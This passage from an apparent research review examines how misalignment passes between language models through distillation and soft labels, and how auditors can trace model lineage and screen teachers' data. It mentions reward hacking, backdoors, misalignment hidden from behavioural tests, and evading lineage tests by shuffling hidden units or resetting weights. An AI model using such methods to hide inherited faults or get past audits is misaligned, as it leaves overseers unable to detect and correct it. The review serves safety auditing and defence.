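On everyday requests, on-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than hard labels did, even though the student never trained on the teacher's text. This fits Cloud and colleagues' theorem, which holds whatever inputs the student trains on. Removing the student's misaligned answers before each update made no difference, although the filter discarded 15 to 20 percent of the student's answers. The teacher must therefore have changed the student through its scores on answers that looked harmless.

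The everyday requests are not a strict test of subliminal learning, because some asked for advice or tutoring. An answer that passed the filter could still contain slightly bad advice, which a model with any ancestry might learn from. This explanation is less likely to apply to the mathematics problems. Training on them passed on much less misalignment, even though each round used more than six times as many examples, but the misalignment rate was still about four times that of the original model.

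In a further test, students learned from the teacher's soft labels on the correct solutions supplied with the mathematics problems. No misaligned model had written any of the text, but the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent when the teacher wrote the solutions. Inspecting the text would not have revealed the problem, because the misalignment came from the probabilities in the teacher's soft labels.

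Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's influence from that of the data. They trained Qwen3-14B students with one misaligned model as the teacher and had a different one write the answers. Students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers about 52 percent of the time, whichever model had written the text. For students of a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the rate was 13 or 16 percent, depending on the writer. The teacher also determined which kinds of request brought out the misalignment, while the choice of data mainly affected how much misalignment the students picked up.

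### From one generation to the next

The student in these experiments was a copy of the model that the teacher came from, whereas a developer's next model has a more complicated history. Cloud and colleagues point out that a model is likely to be misaligned at some stage before its alignment training is complete. Data it generates at that stage could affect later versions even after careful filtering. They see a particular risk in the common practice of letting a model attempt many tasks and then training on its successful attempts.

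The table breaks this concern into steps. It lists the closest evidence for each step from the experiments described so far.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| An unfinished model becomes misaligned | Observed after several kinds of narrow fine-tuning |
| It solves ordinary tasks, and a filter keeps the good answers | Tested with mathematics reasoning and everyday requests |
| A successor from the same checkpoint trains on them | Misalignment passed on |
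| The successor starts from a different checkpoint | Tested mainly with animal preferences |
| Alignment training follows | Removed visible misalignment from fine-tuned students |
| The successor generates data for the next model | Cloud's and Askin's experiments cover one generation |

The first step can happen without anyone deliberately training on harmful data. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which misalignment arose from reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Askin and colleagues cite evidence from production training pipelines that filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the later misalignment.

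Whether the successor starts from the same checkpoint matters more. Continuing to train an existing model, or restarting from its base, comes close to the conditions in which misalignment was passed on, while pretraining a new model from scratch does not. Tang and colleagues found that animal preferences could still pass between separately pretrained models, but the effect with number sequences was usually much weaker.

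The data could also enter a new model during pretraining. Askin and colleagues studied this with a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two valid answers, one of which they labelled misaligned. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on misaligned answers in one domain and measured how often it gave them in other domains. On the hardest task, this rate rose from 7 to 15 percent when they raised the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the easiest task, the share made little difference. The labels have no moral content, so this shows only that early exposure can make a later fault spread more widely.

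In the Llama experiment, hard labels on everyday requests passed on about two-thirds of the teacher's misalignment above the original rate, and mathematics problems passed on about a quarter. If each student then taught the next and passed on the same fraction, a rough calculation suggests that the third student would still be about 22 points above the original rate with everyday requests, but only about 1 point above it with mathematics. The real fractions could be quite different, because each new teacher would be less misaligned than the last and each developer would add its own training.

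### Would it matter in production?

Ordinary training would probably keep a model from picking up most hidden signals. Developers rarely train on one model's outputs alone. If those outputs make up 1 percent of the data, they contribute only 1 percent of the average training step, and the rest of the data pushes the model in other directions. Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the data can also destroy the signal. Full fine-tuning also needs many more examples than LoRA to pick it up.

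Most of the teachers were also so misaligned that a developer would probably notice. The Llama teachers gave misaligned answers 83 percent of the time. In the first-order theory, halving the teacher's weight change also halves the student's step towards the teacher, so a subtler fault should have a weaker effect on the student.

Alignment seems easier to pass on than misalignment. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students further with an aligned teacher, all three kinds of distillation brought the rate of misaligned answers close to the original model's. This worked even when the training text was the same harmful data that had caused the misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier safety training may have made them easier to realign. A successor that goes through thorough alignment training might therefore lose any misalignment it inherited.

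A small share of a large dataset can still contain many examples, and Tang and colleagues found that training on more new examples strengthened the effect under full fine-tuning. Mixing also protects less if a flawed teacher supplies soft labels or scores for the whole dataset, because the teacher then also influences training on text that people or other models wrote.

Realignment that appears successful may also hide misalignment without removing it. When Nadaf placed a trigger prompt before the questions, one of his edited models again favoured misaligned answers. He cites a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common treatments for emergent misalignment can leave models misaligned in particular contexts. Askin and colleagues found low rates of misalignment after realignment, but they tested with ordinary questions, which would not reveal this problem.

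The risk therefore depends heavily on how a developer uses the earlier model. It is greatest when an unfinished model provides soft labels for a successor built from the same checkpoint, or scores that successor's answers. It is much smaller when the developer adds a few filtered answers from an unrelated model to a large and varied dataset, unless the filter missed bad advice in those answers.

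## What lineage can and cannot tell an auditor

Tests of a model's behaviour can miss an inherited fault, because the fault may appear only in certain contexts and the data that passed it on may look harmless. Cloud and colleagues therefore propose that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data came from and how they were made.

Some evidence suggests that a teacher's behaviour does not fully predict what it passes on. Tang and colleagues took the documents used to train a teacher to love bears and rewrote them to state the preference in the first person. This strengthened the teacher's preference, but its students picked up less of it. An auditor who tested only the teachers would have wrongly expected the one with the stronger preference to pass on more of it.

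The proposal depends on auditors being able to trace a model's lineage, but public records are poor. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reports that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage. Existing records can also be wrong, as the mislabelled Pythia seeds showed, so auditors need ways to check them.

### Testing the weights for a common start

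Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. They treat only the initial weights as random, so two models that started from different random weights count as independent, even if they were trained on the same data or one is a student that closely imitates the other.

The test relies on permutation symmetry. Random initialization and ordinary training treat all the hidden units in a layer alike, so a copy of a model with its units shuffled is as likely an outcome of training as the model itself. An unrelated second model should resemble the shuffled copies as much as it resembles the original, whereas a related one should fit the original order much better. The basic procedure is as follows:

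1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random, along with their connections, so that it still computes the same function.
3. Measure the similarity again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T shuffled copies.
5. Count the copies that are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. If there are K of them, the p-value is (1 + K)/(T + 1).

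With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so even a layer of 10 units would match in perfect order once in 3.6 million cases. The test then combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues applied these tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The table compares Llama 2 7B with some of the others. The last column gives the logarithm of the divergence between the two models' output probabilities, so a lower number means more similar outputs.

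| Model | Related to Llama 2? | p-value from weights | Log divergence of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | under 10^−307 | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | under 10^−307 | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | under 10^−307 | −10.24 |

The false alarm rate is known exactly. A threshold of 0.01 flags 1 percent of independent pairs on average, or one or two of the 141 in this collection. Related pairs gave such small p-values that an auditor could set a far stricter threshold and still detect them. There is no similar guarantee against missing a related pair, but the tests detected all 69 in the collection, including Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens.

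Anyone can defeat these tests by shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning. This leaves its outputs unchanged, but its weights no longer line up with its ancestor's. A low p-value is therefore strong evidence that two models are related, even if the auditor distrusts the second model's developer, but a high p-value is reassuring only if nobody tried to hide a connection.

A second test withstands shuffling. The feed-forward layers in Llama models compute

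D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is the nonlinear rule, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of values unit by unit. Anyone who reorders the rows of G must apparently reorder those of U in the same way to preserve the output. The test matches the two models' units once by the values from G and once by those from U, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models, both recover the same shuffle.

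This version has no exact false-alarm rate, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained any one of its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch. It can also compare individual layers. All 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B matched layers of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Meta had pruned it, and only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no counterpart.

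Neither test can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Neither can detect distillation, which is a bigger gap for subliminal learning. The tests can show that a suspect teacher and student share a starting point, but not that the student trained on the teacher's outputs.

### Recovering the family tree

To find out which model came first, Horwitz and colleagues combine two measurements of the weights. The first is the distance between two models. In a family of 21 models, it had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps separating them on the family tree. Distance is the same in both directions, so the second measurement, kurtosis, supplies the order. For a layer with weights w and mean weight μ, it is

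E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])².

Kurtosis is high when a few weights lie far from the rest. Four weights of 1 and four of −1 have a kurtosis of 1. If the eight weights are instead 2, −2 and six zeros, their variance is the same but their kurtosis is 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis mostly rises during broad training such as pretraining and falls during specialized fine-tuning. If one of two models is a specialized version of the other, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

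An algorithm then chooses the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that run against the expected direction. The auditor has to know which kind of training each model received. Every model in the tree has just one parent, so the method can't represent merges. Shuffling the hidden units would probably defeat the method, since it compares weights position by position.

### Tests without the weights

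Auditors often can't see the weights of commercial models, and comparing outputs is a poor substitute for comparing weights. In the table above, Llama 2's outputs differ more from those of its descendant, Code Llama, than from those of the unrelated Llama 1 and Amber.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that use only models' outputs. One compares two models' next-token predictions, using models known to be unrelated as controls. The other builds a tree from the similarity of the models' outputs, but the tree has no root and doesn't show which model came first.

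Their own method, TRACE, needs an interface that returns the probabilities a model gives to a text the auditor supplies. Let S_m be the average log-probability per token that model m gives to the correct answers for some task. The change in fit from model f to model m is then

δ(f → m) = E[ S_m − S_f ],

where E averages over examples of the task. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on medicine, then fine-tunes the result on law. Compared with the base, the final model fits both subjects better. Compared with the medical model, it has improved only on law, which identifies the medical model as its parent. In the opposite direction the fit to law falls, so the order is clear too. TRACE scores every possible parent and child in this way and picks the tree with the highest total score.

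On 25 small family trees, TRACE identified 74 percent of parents correctly when it used the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would give about 17 percent for trees of seven models. But the method assumes that the auditor knows the base model and every fine-tuning task, that no intermediate model is missing, and that nobody merged any models. An auditor who knows all this might have little left to find out except the order of fine-tuning.

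*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) comes closest to checking the origin of training data. Its tests let a developer check whether another model, or a piece of text, is independent of the developer's own model. They require the developer's training data, plus either many tokens from the other party or retraining several language models. An outside auditor would therefore need the developer's cooperation.

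### Subliminal transfer as an ancestry test

In 2025, subliminal learning looked like a possible test of shared ancestry. An auditor could give one model a favourite animal, train another on numbers the first generated, and see whether the second picked up the preference. The transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was consistent with the report that they share an initialization.

The test now looks unreliable because unrelated models can pass it too. Suppose that, as in Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments with numbers, 97 percent of students pass if they share the teacher's checkpoint and 19 percent pass if they share neither random weights nor data order. If one in a hundred of the pairs an auditor tests shares a checkpoint, a pair that passes has only about a 5 percent chance of sharing one. With soft labels, the chance would be even lower.

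A negative result is also weak evidence, because some models hardly transmit traits even to their own copies. An auditor who can inspect the weights has no reason to use such a test.

### Comparing a model with its ancestor

Auditors can compare a model with its verified ancestor to look for what training changed, without having to guess which questions would reveal a fault.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this can reveal. The researchers ran the same unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the activations,

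d = E[ h_after(x) − h_before(x) ],

at the first few tokens of the text. When they added a scaled-up version of d to the model's activations, it wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data, although the input had nothing to do with that data. An AI agent that could use these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only question the model. The tests covered models with false beliefs, emergent misalignment and subliminally learned preferences.

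As with task vectors, using the wrong ancestor would mix unrelated differences into d.

The traces were so clear partly because the fine-tuning was narrow. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Commercial models go through long and varied training after pretraining, so comparing them with their base models may reveal much less. A developer could also deliberately weaken the traces by mixing in pretraining text.

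Lineage can also point an auditor to known weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts developed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models. They also cite a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) that works less well without the base model's weights.

### Judges related to the model they assess

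Auditors often use one language model to grade another, and the two may be related. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges favoured student models trained on synthetic data from a model related to the judge. The judge was either the data generator itself, a model with an inheritance relationship to it, or a model from the same family.

An auditor therefore has to check how the judge is related to both the tested model and its teachers. The teachers are harder to identify, because weight tests don't detect distillation. The bias also doesn't require matching weights, since a judge could prefer a familiar writing style.

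Some experiments on subliminal learning used judges related to the models they screened. In Cloud and colleagues' mathematics experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 screened the reasoning of a teacher fine-tuned from GPT-4.1. The study of preference leakage measured which answers judges preferred, not whether they overlooked misalignment, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was too lenient a filter. A judge from another model family would have been a useful check.

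### Screening a teacher's data

Filtered training data can look clean even when the discarded text reveals the trait. In one set of soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues' filter removed about a quarter of the texts written by students of biased teachers, mostly because they mentioned the target animal or something associated with it. It removed about 4 percent of the control students' texts. An auditor who saw only the remaining text would have missed this difference, so developers should keep a record of what their filters reject.

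A list of forbidden words requires knowing the trait in advance. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, introduced a method called STIFLE that looks for an unknown trait. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects all its data in about the same way, while the skills needed for different tasks vary. The procedure is as follows:

1. Have the suspect teacher generate datasets for several different tasks.
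2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the teacher's base model on each dataset.
3. Subtract the base model's weights from each copy to get one weight update per task.
4. Look for the direction that the updates share most consistently.

If Δ̄ is the average update and S is the covariance matrix of the updates, the estimated trait direction is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄.

Suppose three updates have components of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 along a trait direction, and 5, 5 and 2 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average update points mostly towards the skill. But the variances are about 0.0067 and 2. The two sets of components are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average by the corresponding variance, giving 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill. The result points almost exactly in the trait direction.

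Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher's ten tasks included number sequences, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the direction from the other nine and edited that task's weight update Δ to

Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û,

where û is the estimated direction with length 1. With a suitable α between 0 and 1, the edit removed the preference and kept performance on the task, which they did not measure for code.

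Larger values of α helped to identify the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even in answer to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. It also mentioned the animal when asked for its least favourite. An auditor can therefore learn which animal the trait involves, but not whether the model likes or dislikes that animal, perhaps because any α above 1 reverses the trait's part of the update. At still higher values, the model wrote nonsense.

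STIFLE returns a direction whether or not the teacher has a trait, and Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure whose results a person must interpret. The most consistent direction could reflect something harmless, such as how the teacher formats answers. A slight tendency to deceive might also be harder to spot than an animal's name in an answer about Paris.

The method also depends on lineage records, because the auditor needs the base checkpoint and several varied datasets known to come from one teacher. All the experiments used one model, LoRA at rank 8 and the same system prompt for every task. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors and other traits that appear only under certain conditions to future work, though an attacker would have good reason to choose such a trait.

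### Changing or resetting the base

A developer can also try to avoid inherited traits by breaking the lineage, most easily by choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this probably reduces the risk from training on filtered number sequences but offers little protection when training on soft labels.

The developer also has to know that the two bases are different, which can't be reliably inferred from the models' names or the companies that made them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. If neither model's weights are public, the developer may have to take the provider's word for it.

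A more drastic option is to train the student from random weights. Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning methods train a model to stop showing some capability, such as dangerous knowledge, but a little fine-tuning often brings it back, so it must still be in the weights. When the researchers trained a randomly initialized student on the unlearned model's outputs, the student learned the wanted behaviour but did not acquire most of the hidden capability.

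The main drawback is the computation needed for the student to relearn language from the beginning. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called UNDO, which adds noise to the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damaged copy by distillation. More noise makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computation.

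These results concern capabilities that the teacher no longer shows in its outputs. A trait that still affects the teacher's probabilities is a different problem, because the student trains on those probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that student models picked up such traits even when their random initial weights were unrelated to the teacher's. But those students had already been pretrained, so the result doesn't show how much of a trait would reach a student that learns everything from its teacher.

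Traits may also transfer when the student's weights are only partly reset. In Brockers and colleagues' digit classifiers, giving the student new random hidden layers weakened the transfer but did not stop it, as long as the student kept the teacher's original output layers. Adding noise to a copy of a language model likewise preserves part of its old weights unless the noise is overwhelming.

A full reset might not protect the student for long either. Distillation makes it behave like the teacher, and this kind of matching partly restored subliminal learning in Cloud and colleagues' digit classifiers. If the developer later fine-tunes the student on new data from the same teacher, it may pick up the teacher's traits more readily than an unrelated model. No one has yet shown this in language models.

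Resetting the weights also removes the evidence an auditor would look for. Unless the developer kept a record of the distillation, an auditor who relies on Zhu and colleagues' tests would conclude that the two models are unrelated.
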